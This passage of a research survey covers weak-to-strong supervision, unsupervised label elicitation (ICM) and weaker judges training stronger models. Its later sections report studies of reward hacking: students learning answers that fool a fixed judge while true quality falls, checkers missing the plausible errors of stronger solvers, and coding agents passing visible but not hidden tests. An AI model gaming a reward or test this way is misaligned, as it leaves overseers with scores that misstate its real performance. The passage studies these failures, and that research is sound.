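The inputs, the labels and the trained student are identical in both cases, so we could not tell from any amount of further unlabelled data whether training had made the student better or worse than its supervisor.

The proofs assume a linear student and squared error, and all the experiments are synthetic. In one simulated group of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no structure. It is unknown how often real language models behave like the group with structured errors.

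### Do the gains survive a change of preferences?

A student may also learn what its supervisor got right on one dataset without learning anything that carries over to another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this for reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Weak models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from a dataset's original preference labels, then labelled further comparisons for students with 8 billion parameters. The researchers tested each student on the dataset it had trained on and on two others about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differed in their questions, answer styles and labelling methods.

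The following results are for a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset. They show its lead over the weak supervisor in percentage points.

| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weak labels | +1.7 | +1.5 | +4.8 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | +8.1 | +7.6 |
| Stopping early | +2.5 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| Anchoring | +3.6 | +8.2 | +7.9 |

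Le and colleagues propose anchoring, which adds a penalty when the student's internal activations on an answer move away from those of the original pretrained model. Their reasoning is that the pretrained model already has broadly useful features, which training on one narrow dataset can overwrite. Anchoring doesn't fully solve the problem, since a Qwen student trained with it on the same dataset still fell 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful.

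The performance gap recovered was a poor predictor of whether gains would carry over to other datasets. One Qwen student trained with the confidence loss recovered 1,537% of its gap, but other results for this pair of models imply that the ceiling was only 0.08 points above the supervisor's score. The student therefore beat its supervisor by about 1.2 points. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student scored 0.4 points below its supervisor.

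Still, the paper's results are better than its title suggests. Students trained on plain weak labels beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 transfers to another dataset, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. On unfamiliar datasets they fell an average of 6.4 points short of the strong model's ceiling, but Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 points of this to the weak labels. The rest remained when the student learned from the training dataset's original labels. When preferences shifted, most of the shortfall therefore came from training on one narrow dataset, and weak supervision made it somewhat worse.

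### Using a weak model as a contrast

All the methods so far treat at least some of the weak model's labels as something to match. But the difference between two weak models' predictions can also guide a student, as it did for the 8-billion-parameter model that two weaker helpers improved at mathematics. It indicates what the better helper does differently, even if neither is worth imitating. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu and colleagues give the student this target:

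target logits = student's original logits + α × (better model's logits − worse model's logits)

Suppose a strong student gives the correct token B a probability of 0.4 and the wrong token A 0.6. The better of two weak models gives B 0.3, and the worse one gives it 0.1. Imitating the better weak model would lower the student's probability of B to 0.3. But the odds of B are 3.86 times as high in the better weak model as in the worse one. Multiplying the student's odds by 3.86, as the formula does when α is 1, raises the probability of B to 0.72.

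The two weak models can differ in size, in whether they have had reinforcement learning, or in whether the hint in their prompt is correct. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the difference between a weak model before and after reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* treats both methods as cases of one objective, which rewards the student for following the difference between the weak models and penalises it for moving away from a fixed reference model.

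The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics. The figures from Yu and colleagues are averages across four sets of problems, and those from Feng and colleagues are for the 2024 AIME, a US competition.

| Study and contrast | Worse model | Better model | Student before | After direct distillation | After using the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu: before and after reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 48.8% | 17.0% | 46.5% | 51.8% |
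| Yu: smaller and larger model | 1.7% | 14.9% | 17.0% | not reported | 23.0% |
| Yu: wrong and correct hints | 14.9% (no hint) | 14.9% (no hint) | 17.0% | not reported | 18.4% |
| Feng: before and after reinforcement learning, 7B student | 28.5% | 51.3% | 56.7% | about 50% | 63.1% |
| Feng: before and after reinforcement learning, Qwen 4B student | 28.5% | 51.3% | 72.5% | not reported | 77.6% |

In the first row, the better model is smaller than the student but far stronger at mathematics, so the student is not really learning from a weaker model. The fourth row is the clearest test because the student was already ahead of its teacher. Direct distillation lowered the student to roughly the teacher's level, while the contrast from the same teacher raised its accuracy by 6.4 points.

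The effects were smaller on programming problems, where the score of Yu and colleagues' student rose from 57.6% to 58.8% with the size contrast and to 58.7% with the hints. Direct distillation on mathematics lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test from 26.3% to 25.9%, while the reinforcement-learning contrast raised it to 27.0%.

The before-and-after contrast works because of how reinforcement learning changes a model. If training maximises a reward *r* with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, the best possible result satisfies

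log(probability after ÷ probability before) = r/β − a constant for each prompt

The difference between the two weak models therefore contains the reward. Feng and colleagues use this difference to give the larger student feedback on every token without running reinforcement learning on it. Running 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the small model and 320 hours for the 7B student. The transfer took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs. For the same number of reinforcement-learning steps, transferring from the small model gave the 7B student better results than training it directly. In a similar test, a Qwen 4B student only matched direct training, at 63.5%.

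The contrast becomes unreliable when the student writes text to which both weak models assign very low probabilities, because the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large but uninformative. This may explain why one student averaged 48.8% when training covered the first 2,000 tokens of each answer and 45.6% when it covered 6,000. Yu and colleagues also found that the student learned little when α was very small, and that a large α lowered its scores on most tests.

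In *Weak-Driven Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) average a strong model's logits with those of an earlier, weaker version of itself, then train the mixture to predict the correct token. Suppose the strong model gives a wrong token a probability of only 0.01, while the weak one gives it 0.4. If the only alternative is the correct token and the two models have equal weight, the mixture gives the wrong token a probability of about 0.076. The training pressure against the wrong token is proportional to that probability. Half of it reaches the strong model, which is still nearly four times what the model would get on its own. The strong model therefore keeps learning to reject an error it had almost stopped making. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this method raised scores by up to 5.9 points in mathematics and 4.4 in programming across four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

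### Where the correct answers came in

These successes show that a weak signal can bring out abilities a strong model already has. They are less informative about tasks for which nobody has the answers, because nearly every experiment used correct answers at some point before the final test. Burns and colleagues trained their weak supervisors on correct answers, and the trust functions learned from them too. The small models in the before-and-after contrasts had been trained on problems with checkable answers. The hints required a known solution, and weak-driven learning needs the correct token at every step. Of the contrasts described here, only the one between a smaller and a larger model could be constructed without answers.

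Burns and colleagues also used known answers to choose their methods. They checked their results against these answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half the language tasks until later. A developer without the answers could not have known that the confidence loss would work well on the language questions, or that some chess students would have done better without the labels.

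The student's knowledge may also be unusually easy to bring out in these tests, because its pretraining data contained human answers to similar questions. The AlexNet experiment is some evidence against this, since its students had never seen a labelled picture. If the supervisors are human, a model that has read a lot of human writing may also copy their mistakes more easily than it copies a small model's, and recovery almost vanished in the experiment where mistakes were easy to copy.

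A modest number of trusted answers could remove some of the uncertainty. In Li and Cai's linear setting, the number needed to weight *m* supervisors well depends on *m*, not on the size of the student. With *n* trusted answers whose mean square is at most *s*, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most s(m − 1)/n. For five supervisors, 100 trusted answers and s = 1, this bound is 0.04. The trusted answers have to come from the same kind of task the student will work on, and they are hardest to get when that task is beyond the people supplying them.

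## When do a model's own judgements beat human labels?

Since a strong student can correct many of a weaker supervisor's mistakes, a developer might drop the supervisor and train the model on its own labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It assumes that a pretrained model already has the relevant concept, such as whether a solution is correct, and that training only has to bring it out.

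### Finding labels that predict one another

ICM starts with a set of claims to label true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It looks for the complete set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of each label's log probability, given all the other labels) − number of contradictions

The first part measures *mutual predictability*. The pretrained model assigns a probability to each example's label, given all the other labelled examples in its prompt. If the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, each is easy to predict from the rest. Suppose four labels each have a probability of 0.9 given the other three. Their log probabilities add up to −0.42. A set whose labels each have a probability of 0.4 scores lower, at −3.67.

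The second part counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, such as when two different answers to one problem are both marked true. Without this penalty, the search might label every claim true, which would make the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

Nobody could try every possible set of labels for 2,000 claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick another example, or go back to an earlier one, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the current labels.
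3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has dropped by *d*, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where *T* starts at 10 and declines.
5. When the examples have labels, fine-tune the model on them.

The search has a 61% chance of accepting a drop of 5 when *T* is 10, but less than a 2% chance after 2,000 steps. It can therefore recover from a bad start, yet rarely accepts such drops later. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

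### Correct labels and crowdsourced labels

Wen and colleagues trained Llama models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. The tasks were checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca).

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | The dataset's own labels |
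|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Truthfulness | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Preferences | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowdsourced) |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about a point of training on correct answers. On preferences, it beat crowdsourced labels by 2.5 points. But each crowdsourced training label was one person's opinion, whereas the test treated the majority vote of four people as the right answer. ICM was therefore slightly better than noisy individual votes for training a model to predict what most people prefer.

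ICM beat people most clearly on a task that people do badly. The task was to identify which of two blog posts was by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached 79.7%, compared with 80.5% with correct labels, and it also beat prompting with the annotators' labels.

### Training an assistant without human labels

In the latest version of the study, Wen and colleagues also trained a general assistant. The pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet judged which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant in the same way, using production-grade human labels.

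The two assistants scored about equally on average, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they don't measure which assistant people would prefer.

In the first version of the experiment, Wen and colleagues used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the unsupervised assistant beat the human-supervised one. In the latest version, the reward model results also differed between models. Supervision with 5,000 human labels did slightly worse than ICM for Claude 3.5 Haiku but better for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult sets of test questions, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

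Here the stronger model made better use of human labels, at least when they were plentiful and of good quality. This is the opposite of a crossover in which human labels stop helping as models get stronger. With only 512 human labels, both models did worse than with ICM on 5,000 unlabelled pairs.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter?

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same data. They first put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which alone recovered 53–93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On the preference task, using a single randomly labelled example scored within a point of using correct labels. Much of the improvement on these tests therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

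Two further steps, *bootstrapping* and removing contradictions after each round, recovered most of the rest. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples and then uses those labels in its prompt to label more. Together, the two steps recovered 83–100% of the gap with prompting and 91–99% with fine-tuning. Neither searches for the most mutually predictable set of labels, though bootstrapping may increase predictability indirectly. Bootstrapping was also much faster, labelling 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

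Coherence still seems to matter apart from accuracy. Wen and colleagues replaced ICM's labels with randomly altered ones of equal accuracy, and the model did substantially worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same effect when a model predicted how groups of people answer surveys. Less coherent labels of equal accuracy lowered performance by about 8 points.

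Random errors are usually easier to overcome than consistent ones, but these tests put a limited number of examples in a prompt, probably too few for random errors to average out. ICM's errors are also ones the model tends to make anyway, so they confuse it less about the task.

The follow-up gives several reasons to discount the original results:

- On TruthfulQA, the rule for detecting contradictions used the correct labels. It forced answers to share a label whenever their true labels matched, so one obviously false answer could reveal that others were false. Wen and colleagues found that removing the rule made results only moderately worse.
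- On the author-gender task, the untrained model already scored about 75%, not 65% as first reported, and correct labels brought it only to about 78%. The model was far better than the annotators before ICM did anything.
- Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code. On preferences, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to 46%.

The near-tie with correct labels also depends on having little data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this scale. They suggest that a model can learn something new from large amounts of correct data, but not from its own labels.

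### The concept the model finds may not be the one people meant

If nobody supplies labels, the information in them has to come from pretraining. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a related case in which *N* correct answers are known. With high probability, and leaving out a small constant, a full set of answers has an accuracy of at least

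accuracy on the known answers − √(b/N)

Here *b* is −log₂ of the probability that the pretrained model gives to the whole set. With 1,000 known answers, the deduction is 0.22 for a set with b = 50 and 0.32 for a less coherent one with b = 100. The guarantee is best when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the true answers. ICM has no known answers, so the guarantee does not cover it directly, but such methods could fail when the two sets of probabilities are far apart. This could happen because pretraining teaches a model what people write, which may differ from what is true or what a developer wants.

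ICM's score doesn't measure whether the labels match what the developer meant. Suppose the task is to label political comments as factually correct or incorrect. Labels that instead mark comments as left-wing or right-wing also follow a single idea, and each label can be predicted from the others. If the model recognises political leaning more readily than factual accuracy, the wrong labels can get the higher score.

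Contrast-consistent search, described in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), answers each question with both "yes" and "no", then looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives the two answers confident, opposite scores. Truth fits this description, since one answer is true and the other false, but so does any other property that only one of the answers has, such as agreeing with a character in the prompt. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the method's requirements, and showed experiments in which it found a prominent feature instead of knowledge.

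Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It excludes features that vary from example to example without a pattern, but not a second concept that is just as consistent. They also give an example in which the intended concept is too obscure to find, using poem pairs in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. With ICM, the model did no better than guessing when told only to judge which poem was better.

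A more dangerous mistake would be for a model to learn what people believe instead of what is true. ICM's high score on TruthfulQA is some evidence that it avoids this mistake, because the questions target popular misconceptions. But many of those misconceptions are well known, so the pretraining text probably includes corrections. None of these experiments tests a harder case that the mentor of the follow-up project described in a discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, in which a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

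### Three stress tests and two remedies

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets to test the objection. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM and also tested several probes of the model's activations. They trained one of these, an *easy-to-hard* probe, on correct labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers), hoping it would also work on harder questions.

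In the first test, the data contained a feature more prominent than truth. When the prompt for a mathematics problem included a professor's randomly assigned preference for one of two answers, most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. On political comments, nearly every method followed political leaning more closely than factual correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness.

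The second test used unbalanced data. A developer looking for malicious computer commands, for example, may have almost only safe examples to learn from. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use these examples, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On mathematics, however, some probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong.

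The third test mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the politics. Every method without correct labels for the task either was about as confident about the politics as about the mathematics or failed in some other way. Canavan and colleagues report that bootstrapping came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct.

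Neither of two attempted remedies worked reliably across the three tests. The first combined up to 256 probes, in case at least one tracked the truth. The second combined unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard training, so that easy questions with known answers could help exclude the wrong concepts. One type of combined probe did follow factual correctness on the political comments, but it failed to separate sexual explicitness from general toxicity in another dataset.

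Canavan and colleagues did not fine-tune any models, and they chose their datasets to be difficult, so these results do not show how often such failures would occur in practice. But a developer without an answer key might not notice them, because the wrong concept can produce labels as confident and consistent as those from the right one.

### How far do easy questions carry over?

Easy-to-hard training is attractive because people can often answer easy questions reliably even when they can't answer the hard ones, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked questions from six datasets by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had performed on them, and divided each dataset into ten levels. They then fine-tuned models on one level at a time. The benefit was largest at neighbouring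 levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes fine-tuning made the model worse.

Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which may partly explain why their results disagree with more optimistic studies. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy problems improved results on harder ones of the same form with every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning did best.

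It is also hard to choose the easy questions. Kordi and colleagues found that school grade, expert ratings and other human measures of difficulty mostly correlated weakly with how difficult questions were for models. Questions that people can answer reliably may therefore not be easy for the model.

### Questions without an answer key

The human labels that ICM beat were noisy, and the questions had an answer or at least a majority verdict to serve as one. Correct labels did slightly better than ICM, and thousands of good human labels were better for the stronger reward model. Two later studies apply ICM to values, where people might seem harder to replace.

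*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to everyday moral judgements. For all four models tested, ICM's labels agreed with crowdsourced human judgements at least 81% of the time, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. However, one of the two main datasets included only cases on which most annotators agreed. The results show that a model can predict common moral opinions without human labels, but not that its judgement is better than people's when people disagree.

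Mahbub and colleagues tested how well a model could predict people's answers to survey questions in different countries. ICM did about as well as training on the actual majority answers, with 71.7% accuracy against 71.2%. It did poorly for some countries, probably because the pretraining text represented them badly. For Nigeria, adding human answers to the four questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy by about 33 points, to 70%. With four randomly chosen questions, accuracy was only 42%. These figures come from a single random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but they suggest that a few human labels can be valuable where the model knows a group poorly.

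Even this test had survey answers to check against. No such answers exist when a developer wants to know what people would choose in a new situation, or after hearing arguments they have not yet considered. None of these experiments tests whether a model's own labels can replace human judgement in those cases. Wen and colleagues still expect people to write the principles an assistant should follow and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

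## When does a weaker judge's reward stop improving a stronger model?

A supervisor can judge the student's answers instead of labelling examples in advance. This seems to suit a supervisor that is less capable than the student, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Anyone can check by multiplication that two numbers are the factors of a third, even if finding them took a computer years. But most answers can't be checked so simply, and a judge that has to reason about whether an answer is right can be misled by the same things that misled the student.

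### Stronger solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both solvers and checkers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each checker received a problem and one solver's answer, but not the correct answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

Most checkers accepted the large majority of correct answers, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on the solver. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from a newer Qwen model with 32 billion. The comparison covered only problems that every solver sometimes got wrong, so the gap did not arise simply because the stronger solver failed on harder problems.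 The two Qwen models may also be prone to some of the same mistakes, but nearly every checker rejected a smaller share of wrong answers from stronger solvers.

The likely reason is that weak solvers contradict themselves or make visible mistakes. A strong solver that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its wrong answer looks correct. When Zhou and colleagues had another model look for surface errors, it found fewer in stronger solvers' work.

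Problem difficulty mostly affected how often checkers rejected correct answers, rather than how often they accepted wrong ones. Checkers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a checker that solves it incorrectly may reject a correct answer. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. More capable checkers did better on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard mathematics problems their *balanced accuracy* levelled off at about 65%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing gives 50%.

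A second benchmark, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), is more encouraging. *Hard2Verify* contains solutions to recent olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect, and each of the three models then checked its own solutions. On most problems, a model judged a larger share of its steps accurately than it had solved correctly. Pandit and colleagues conclude that a checker may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

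This is a low bar, however, because a checker that approves every step is right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the incorrect ones, so its checking score equals the solving score. A checker beats that score if it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. The weaker checkers in the benchmark did approve nearly every step. All three models also caught errors most easily when the solver was Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver of the three. Checking can therefore be easier than solving for any one model even while a fixed checker falls behind an improving solver.

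### How much filtering can gain

The simplest use of a checker is as a filter, which discards the answers the checker rejects. Suppose the solver is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts a share *a* of right answers and detects a share *t* of wrong ones. Then

accuracy after filtering = pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)(1 − t)]

In the following invented example, the checker always accepts 95% of right answers.

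| Solver's accuracy | Wrong answers detected | Accuracy after filtering | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 76.0% | 26.0 |
| 80% | 70% | 92.7% | 12.7 |
| 80% | 30% | 84.4% | 4.4 |

If the solver improves from 50% to 80% and detection falls from 70% to 30%, the gain shrinks from 26 points to about 4. More than half of the loss occurs because a better solver leaves fewer mistakes to remove, and the rest comes from the drop in detection.

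Zhou and colleagues found both large and small gains from filtering. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o as the checker narrowed the gap between Gemma models with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters from 10.3 points to 2.5. With the strongest solvers, filtering gained at most about 10 points, and replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o made little difference because both checkers missed most of the errors.

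A weak filter usually becomes useless long before it becomes harmful. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by a/(1 − t), which is 0.95/0.7, or 1.36, in the last row of the table. Accuracy falls only if this ratio is below 1, which happens when the checker accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones and so has a balanced accuracy below 50%. Zhou and colleagues' checkers fell below 50% on hard verbal reasoning problems, as did 3 of the 29 models that judged steps in Hard2Verify.

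### When the student trains on the verdicts

A filter only chooses among the answers a student already gives, while training on the judge's verdicts changes those answers and can make a rare mistake common.

Suppose 80% of a student's answers are right, 19% contain ordinary mistakes and 1% contain a kind of mistake that the judge always accepts. The judge also accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the ordinary mistakes. In each round, the student learns to give the three kinds of answer in the same proportions as they appear among the accepted answers.

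| Rounds of training | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 98.4% | 32.1% |

The first round has the same effect as filtering. Accuracy rises for about ten rounds because the ordinary mistakes disappear. But fooling answers have a 5% advantage over right ones, which compounds each round. The judge never changes and its approval never falls, so the reward doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. If fooling answers had started at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, they would have taken about 90 rounds longer to reach the same ratio to right answers.

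*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to systematically measure *reward overoptimization*, also called *reward hacking*, in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. It labelled comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which then trained the student. The 6-billion-parameter model also served as the *reference evaluator*, a more trusted measure of quality whose scores were not used to train the student. As the student trained, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the reference evaluator's score rose and then fell.

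For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the reference score:

gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here *d* measures how far the student's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. α reflects how useful the reward is at first, and β how quickly it becomes misleading. The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β*d*. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8, at a distance of 4.5. Lowering β to 0.3 raises the peak to 3.1 and moves it to a distance of 10.3. In the experiments, α was about the same for reward models of every size, but β was smaller for larger ones, so a student trained with a larger reward model could move further before the gain peaked.

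*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) shows the same thing with more recent judges. The students answered medical and scientific questions, and a judge decided which criteria in a list (a rubric) each answer met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Three of the strongest models then available served as the reference panel.

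Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited the student on about 10% of the medical criteria. Such errors made up a growing share of the new credit it gave during training. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early on and 65% by the end. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the student trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong judge's student was still improving when training ended.

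Both judges made similar errors, but the weak judge made them about seven times as often. They gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic.

### Do stronger students exploit a judge sooner?

Early evidence was against the idea that a more capable student finds a judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues compared students with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one, which started with better answers, gained less from the same reward model, but both peaked at almost the same distance from where they began. The gap between the reward model's score and the reference score was also about the same. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

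Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment using the weak judge with students of 14 and 32 billion parameters as well as the original 7 billion. For all three students, the share of wrong new credits started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) varied the sizes of both student and judge, and their results depended on the kind of judge. Students with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters wrote two short stories for each prompt. A judge with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose between them, and training moved the student towards the chosen story. *Reasoning* judges wrote out their thinking before the verdict, while *answer-only* judges gave only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter reference evaluator labelled the examples used to train the judges and rated the students' stories over about 460 training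 steps.

The table shows results for judges with 4 billion parameters. The last column compares the best Elo ratings a student reached under each kind of judge. If one student leads by 100 points, the reference evaluator would prefer that student's stories about 64% of the time.

| Student | When it peaked under the reasoning judge | Lead under the answer-only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end | −35 |
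| 1.7B | Near the end | +113 |
| 4B | About step 320 | +135 |
| 8B | About step 130 | +302 |

Under the reasoning judge, the 8B student peaked highest of the four students but also declined first. Under the answer-only judge, larger students kept doing better. The 8B student reached the highest rating in the study at step 450, with a judge half its size. So a judge smaller than its student can remain useful for a long time, at least according to this reference evaluator.

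The exact steps are uncertain because each combination had only one training run, and one 4B student's rating moved by 76 points between two neighbouring measurements. The 8B student's early peak still disagrees with the older result from Gao and colleagues. They measured distance rather than training steps, but that can't explain the disagreement, because their larger student moved more slowly and so would have peaked later, if anything. Their reward models gave scores without written reasoning, which makes them more like the answer-only judges, and larger students did not decline early under those judges either.

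Two other studies found less reward hacking in more capable models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes safety questions about images, hacking became rarer as models grew. But a reward based only on outcomes still pushed even a 32-billion-parameter model in the wrong direction. A reward that took the answer into account worked better at every size and lowered the largest model's hacking rate to 11.9%.

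*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents a specification and a set of visible tests, then runs hidden tests on the finished program. Both weak and strong models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did much better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though it never disappeared. The agents were trying to pass the visible tests, not training on a judge's reward, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

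A more capable student may be better at fooling its judge, but it may also earn the reward honestly more often, which would leave it less to gain from fooling the judge. None of these studies shows that greater capability by itself makes a judge's reward harmful.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse student

Raychev's team tested each judge on pairs of stories written by people. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did. But the answer-only judges trained the better student in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points at the peak. In five of the eight comparisons, the lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

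More training also made one judge more accurate but less useful. The accuracy of a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters rose from 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better student.

The first reason is that the judge's accuracy is measured on fixed pairs of human stories, while training uses pairs written by a student that changes in response to the judge. Suppose a judge is 83% accurate on the human pairs, and its only error is to prefer a worse story when it has a twist ending. The student learns to write twist endings. Once half of the student's pairs contain a worse story with a twist and a better one without, the judge is right on only 50% of all the student's pairs.

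It also matters what the errors have in common. Let Δ be how much more the student favours the better story in a pair than it did before training. A wrong verdict changes the update to the student by

c × ∇Δ

where *c* is a constant of the training method and ∇Δ is the direction in which the student's parameters would have to move to raise Δ fastest. As with a teacher's labels, scattered errors partly cancel, while errors that all favour one trick add up. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects on a student.

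Raychev and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which they didn't test. Training rewarded the reasoning judges only for their final verdicts, so the judges could have learned reasoning that works for human stories but fails for the student's. The 4B student trained by the 4B reasoning judge seems to show this kind of failure. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the student's stories rose by 163 points, while the reference evaluator's fell by 301.

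*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) seems to conclude the opposite, that reasoning judges are better. The reference evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, and the students had 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the table, an agreement score of 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference evaluator | Reference score of its students |
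|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Rises, then collapses |
| 4B, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Rises little, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, first trained to imitate the reference evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |

The 14B judge agreed most with the reference evaluator, yet its students collapsed. Making answer-only judges larger raised the students' peak performance and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The two 4B judges differed by less than a point in agreement with the evaluator, but their students ended up performing very differently.

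These results conflict less with the story-writing experiment than they first appear to. Raychev's reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, the same method that failed for Liu and colleagues. The answer-only judges are harder to reconcile because they did well in one study and badly in the other. Liu's team trained students for up to 1,200 steps, compared with about 460 for the stories, so some of the story-writing students might have collapsed with longer training.

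### When the reference evaluator is wrong too

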